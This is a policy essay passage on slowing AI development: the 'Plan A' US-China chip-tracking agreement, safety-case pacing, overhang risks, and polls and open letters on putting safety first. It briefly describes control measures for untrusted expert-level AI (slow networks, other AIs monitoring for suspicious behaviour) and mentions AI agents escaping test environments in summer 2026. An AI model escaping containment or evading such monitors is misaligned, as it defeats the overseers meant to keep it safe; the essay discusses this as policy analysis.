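Plan A also begins with a halt, but a temporary one. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The planners think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and power use. The technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare.

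Training then resumes under what the planners call total research transparency. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, and the governments can agree to ban a method that looks dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* states the hope in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The companies don't publish model weights, because a secret project could use the finished models to speed up its research and anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

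Because the plan makes algorithms public, safety cases can't leak them. But secret projects also get the best methods, so the plan relies heavily on their having very few chips. The planners estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI that gave it a decisive advantage. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's computing power could match that leader in about four years. The two figures measure different things, since matching today's best models falls far short of a decisive advantage. But AI is already speeding up research, so the remaining progress might take less than the six or more years these figures imply.

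Both countries then raise the limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and spend up to ten years using them to solve alignment. At first, nobody assumes that these systems have the right motives, so guards search people for storage devices, network connections are kept so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one until alignment is solved.

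The planners' main reason for not making the stop permanent is that agreements often don't last. The American-Russian treaties on nuclear arms lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two. Computers also keep improving, so eventually a university laboratory would have enough equipment to train a dangerous system. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the planners' comparison of Plan A with a full stop, which they call Plan S. People should prefer the full stop if they expect the deal to be stable and think that more capable AI wouldn't help safety research much, or would add more danger than it removed. They should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to be fragile and think capable AI would be useful and containable. This is partly a disagreement about k from the earlier example, the speed at which safety research continues while capability is on hold.

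*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what every chip is doing, but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. This is a serious gap, because the two governments could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. China might suspect that the United States was demanding more testing to protect American companies, and the United States might have the same suspicion about China.

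### Approval by safety case

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. If they aren't convinced, development stops until the company has answered their objections. This approach comes closest to Carlsmith's condition that capability stay within the safety range. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), by a member of the AI Futures Project's circle, argues against relying on it now.

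Westover imagines a magic box that always predicts correctly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that even this wouldn't be enough. Spies could steal the algorithms behind an undeployed model, and a company that waits until danger is near may take longer to stop than it expected. A promise to stop later also does little to persuade rivals, whereas a company that pauses now makes a visible sacrifice. And if a bad incident can block a model, companies have a reason to avoid rigorous tests and public releases, which would leave everyone else knowing less.

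Most of these problems come from examining only deployment. A regulator could require a safety case before training begins and treat theft as one of the dangers. Amodei's proposed law would similarly cover training and internal use.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. So auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to let development continue, and they would probably approve dangerous models. They might also treat companies unequally or hold back a safe model for too long. This matches the earlier point about tests that both sound methods and ones that only look sound would pass.

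Westover would therefore start with rules that an inspector can apply without judging safety. One would make each new model wait six months before it may do AI research. Another would bar all models made after January 2026 from such research. A third would cut spending on computing power for AI research to a tenth of its end-of-2026 level, or to zero. Researchers would use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

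Such rules are easier to enforce but don't account for differences in risk. The risk ceiling that Lifland and colleagues prefer in principle would reward a company for choosing an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. Under a cap on computing power, that choice would only make the company fall behind. Starting with the crude rules and moving to safety cases when auditors can judge them makes sense, but leaves open who decides that the auditors are ready.

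### What politicians might accept

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the options for a slowdown by their politics. Input limits reduce the resources going into AI development, safety gates require a model to pass some standard first, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but companies could probably game them quite easily.

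Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone can oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, because that gives courts, legislators and computer security teams time to adapt. Pacing could even appeal to people who want AI to advance with little interference. If AI advances faster than every institution can adapt, a frightened government may take control of the industry, and moderate pacing now could prevent that.

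Leicht expects American politicians to try some form of slowdown soon, with or without China. If no good version is ready, they will use a blunt one, such as closing a laboratory or ordering companies to use all their chips to serve customers. Detailed designs are therefore useful even while no government wants them. Carlsmith similarly thinks people dismiss international agreements too quickly because of today's politics.

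In early December 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to slow AI development. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate either Plan A or a full stop like MIRI's. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing, and to try to slow China down.

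How slowly that would be depends on the American lead, which Westover puts at several months. A commenter in Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, compares scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. An American model had first exceeded that score six months earlier, on 23 April. The comparison leaves out models that companies in either country have not released.

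Six months is enough for a short pause, as Abu Baker argues. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any country's lead. So America can start a slowdown alone, but it probably can't keep one going long enough to make the risk very small.

Time to prepare is also short. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months, sooner than the one to two years Plan A allows for its monitoring technology. On that schedule, the first checks would have to be crude. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors beside the chips, and Plan A's opening halt only requires inspectors to confirm that nobody is training new models. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could impose domestic limits with almost no preparation.

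### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit that it could help authoritarian governments. Democracies might regulate their AI companies while their rivals leave their own unregulated. An agreement might give China time to catch up, or access to American methods. If advanced AI brings lasting military dominance, the loss of the lead could be permanent.

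Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in America would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal less from a company that had discovered less. If China is six months behind and would advance at half speed without new American models to learn from, a complete American stop could last a year before China caught up. If China could maintain its full speed alone, it would catch up in six months.

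An international agreement is supposed to avoid this, but the terms are hard to settle. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Good verification wouldn't resolve this, because both sides could trust the inspectors completely and still disagree about who should end up stronger. The planners' best answer is that China is currently losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position, while America would get protection from a disaster that its lead can't prevent. That would persuade an American government only if it took the risk of disaster seriously.

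### Concentrating power

Critics of Plan A compared its tracking of chips to an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. That seems right for chips, because a register of data centres and a few factories reveals very little about private life. The objection is stronger against a ban on research, which requires governments to watch what particular people are working on.

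Carlsmith's main concern is that whoever controls AI development internationally might become impossible to remove. Within a country, the regulator that approves AI systems doesn't have to own any. But there may be no neutral regulator between countries, so the easiest way to control everyone could be a single joint project, or one country with enough military power to enforce the rules.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that every kind of restraint is better. Carlsmith points out that the danger from concentrated power could grow during a pause. He suggests dividing authority among several bodies, publishing their decisions and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry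 date protects against permanent tyranny, but it also lets a developer who opposes the rules wait for them to expire.

### Overhang

Plan A holds software back while companies keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then uses dry wood to build huge structures for studying the fire. If the agreement broke down, developers would have far more chips than they have now, and AI could improve itself much faster. An acceleration that takes a year at today's scale would take about five weeks at ten times the speed.

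Software accumulates as well. Under total research transparency, companies publish even the methods that governments then forbid, so a country that left the agreement could use all of them at once. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, more and more companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to try.

The planners would address this by making the chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's army. If the agreement failed, each owner would wreck its chips before the rival could seize them. Carlsmith has also suggested putting approved data centres where an attack could reach them. But the threat has to work within hours, during a crisis between nuclear powers, and the owner must not have copied the important models elsewhere. One of the planners, Thomas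 Larsen, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if this threat and the monitoring are both reliable, and if secret projects are dangerous enough to justify hurrying.

A treaty that stops progress in algorithms leaves less to catch up on, but some danger remains because a country that broke the treaty could start at once. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Such a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

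### A stop that never ends

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite of an overhang. On this account, AI advances quickly because investors expect it to, and a pause would probably end the boom. Only the gradual improvement of chips would remain, and it would be very hard to get the investment back. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, since everyone alive would then die anyway.

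Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a very long stop was unlikely, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares people who worry about such a stop to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She suspects they assume that people now can make good decisions and people later can't. She also thinks that regulating too little would do far more harm than regulating too much.

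wolajacy gives a good reason to expect a slow restart but a weaker one to expect none. Suppose that a pause cut investment to a tenth for good, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years. Developers would be back at their present computing power in under seven years. If investment fell to a hundredth, it would take about thirteen. For existing people, especially old ones, that could be a terrible loss, but on the impersonal view it is almost nothing compared with a substantial reduction in existential risk.

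Governments could keep enforcing a stop long after the danger had passed. Carlsmith thinks giving up superintelligence for ever would be a serious mistake, but he expects any restraint to be too leaky to last that long. This is only partly reassuring, because the same leaks could end a stop before safety research is finished.

The design of a slowdown affects how hard it would be to restart AI development afterward. If companies can keep selling access to existing models, they will still have revenue, staff and a reason to buy chips, so investment need not collapse. But these chips add to the overhang, so governments would have to guard against a sudden acceleration when the slowdown ends. Stricter rules that shrink the industry would make the restart slower.

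## Surveys and open letters: who wants safety to come first

A slowdown that lasts for years needs the support of voters and of at least some of the people who build AI. Pollsters have found plenty of support for caution, but they have mostly asked about speed. A question tests support for putting safety first only if it makes further progress depend on safety. People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing their jobs, and might accept the same development at half the pace. A poll about speed may also miss people who want safety first but don't mind fast progress as long as control stays ahead of it.

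### The public on speed

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

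Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. In a YouGov poll (2026) at the end of May, majorities in every party and age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 1% of respondents thought it was advancing too slowly.

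The Pew and AP-NORC polls had similar results, but they are too different to show whether opinion changed between February and September, including after AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%.

The YouGov and AP-NORC polls also differ on how partisan the issue is. YouGov found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly", a gap of five points. In the AP-NORC poll the gap was 22 points, 76% against 54%. President Trump's opposition to slowing down may have widened the gap, or the polls may differ because of how they worded their questions.

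About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. The question about human control is closer to the control problem, but it leaves out timing, since a person can want both human control and the fastest possible development.

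### Waiting for proof

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has asked the public the clearest question about whether safety should come first. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes its survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025).

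However, the 64% includes people who wanted to ban superhuman AI outright, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, along with those who would accept it once it was proven safe. Both groups would support a halt, but only the second would end it on proof of safety. The figure is therefore an upper limit on support for "safety first, then superintelligence".

In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). At least a third must have given both answers. These are consistent if people want AI to advance slowly and stop short of superhuman systems until those are proven safe, but they could also mean that many people will agree with any option that sounds careful. The Institute published the poll three days before its own statement calling for a ban, so it had an interest in the result.

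Respondents were also pessimistic about getting what they wanted, and half expected companies to develop AI as capable as human experts with minimal safeguards. Few thought that such AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so most did not share the worry about recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects a long gap between expert-level and superhuman AI can reasonably think that proof of safety can wait until expert-level AI exists.

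In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question partly tests whether fear of China outweighs caution, but "careful" could mean anything from better testing to a complete halt. Voters were split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

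### What researchers want

The best-known survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences took part, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, includes their preferences about speed. Respondents chose how fast AI should advance worldwide until 2028 for them to feel most hopeful about humanity's future, on the assumption that no project would escape the change of speed. The results were:

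| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress. The question asked only about a change in speed that would affect every project equally, so respondents did not have to worry that only careful developers would slow down. But such a change would not alter the order of arrival.

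The same survey found much more agreement on another way of changing the order. 70% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. The survey's definition of safety research excluded safety gains that come simply from making AI more capable, a distinction Ren and colleagues later tried to measure. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least a third wanted more emphasis on safety research without wanting slower AI progress.

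More than half of respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on alignment today than on other AI problems.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a larger survey from University College London, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse answers from 4,260 researchers, but the answers date from June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from only about 4% of those invited.

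Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten of the AI researchers surveyed opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Opposing maximum speed is a weak position, since someone could do so and still be happy with the current speed. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Bostrom holds a similar belief but argues for preparing first, so the belief alone doesn't determine which policy people prefer.

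Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI", with the options never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Field found little consensus, though most of the safety researchers (only about ten people) chose "eventually, but not soon". Participants also rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Much of the disagreement over timing therefore seems to be about how hard AI will be to control.

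None of Field's four options made AGI wait for a safety condition, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about one in a survey published in March 2025. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a minority wanted to halt AGI research until there were methods for fully controlling the systems. Most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. These objections are very different, because a researcher who would welcome a halt but expects cheating might support one if inspectors could verify compliance.

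The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. Answers on any one topic may therefore come from a small group with a particular interest in it.

All of these expert surveys predate METR's findings on automated research and the break-ins of summer 2026. They are poor evidence of what AI researchers think now. Across both groups, few of the questions tested support for the safer order:

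| Respondents and date | Subject of the question | Main result | Does it test order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | No |
| US adults, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | No, because it leaves out timing |
| US voters, December 2025 | Care, or speed to stay ahead of China | 80% chose care | Only loosely |
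| US adults, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI only after proof of safety, or never | 64% agreed | Yes, mixed with support for a permanent ban |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Priority of safety research | 70% wanted more | Partly, since it could bring safety forward |
| AI researchers, published March 2025 | No AGI research until full control is possible | A minority agreed | Yes |

### From a pause to a condition to an option

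The open letters of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all express alarm about the pace of AI, but their signatories asked for very different things:

| Date | Request | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
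| July 2026 | Develop the tools to pace automated AI research | No restriction requested |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter, which gathered about 33,700 signatures, according to the Sentience Institute. Its signatories wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and to build powerful systems only when people were confident that the risks were manageable. But they set the minimum length of the pause in months, so a developer could have complied and then resumed training without a better method of control. Roussel and colleagues note that about 60% of Americans backed the call for a pause, yet the leading companies did not pause.

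Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not require any company to delay its work.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, is the only one of these texts that explicitly puts safety before development. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that they were calling for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. By November 2025 the statement had more than 50,000 signatures,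 including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from left and right, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

The first condition puts control before capability, though it relies on scientists' agreement as a sign of control. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or who would count them. The second condition requires public consent, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. This would answer Häggström's complaint that Bostrom's timing model leaves out consent. The ban covers only superintelligence, so its supporters can still disagree about whether companies should build AGI first.

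The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the American government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked for what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, but did not agree on when to use it.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The count later rose to 1,171 and then to 1,386. Stan correctly describes the letter as "not a call to stop". Other reporters missed this distinction. For example, ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, treated the letter as a request to slow AI immediately.

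The letter's request was modest, so people with different aims could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that companies and countries "must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Amodei signed too, although he rejects a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while Meta declined to comment even though its chief AI scientist had signed. The letter is politically valuable because a slowdown would need these people's cooperation, but their signatures don't show what capability level or failed test would make them stop.

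### Refusals, priorities and price

A list of signatures leaves out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign. Some of them care a great deal about safety, so not every refusal should be counted as a vote for speed. *Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 review of how people evaluate AI, describes critics of the 2023 letters who thought the signatories were neglecting present harms or trying to hold back competitors. It also records the complaint that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused them.

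Surveys have the same problem in a milder form. If researchers who wanted slower progress were twice as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, the 35% among respondents would correspond to only 21% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to 52%. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, revealed little about the questions beforehand and found no sign of a large bias. But at least one researcher, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

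It is also hard to tell how strongly people hold these views. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often. These results are compatible with surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, although O'Donovan and colleagues treat them as a correction to such surveys. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and a person can believe that while worrying more about something happening now. The low ranking still matters for political will, because people seldom change their vote over their fifth or sixth concern.

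Support can also shrink when people are told what something would cost them. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. That question was about building something rather than holding it back, but support for a slowdown might be just as sensitive. The questions about whether AI is moving too fast didn't mention any downside of slowing it, such as a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension. Fox News did mention China, but didn't tell voters how much of America's lead they would be giving up.
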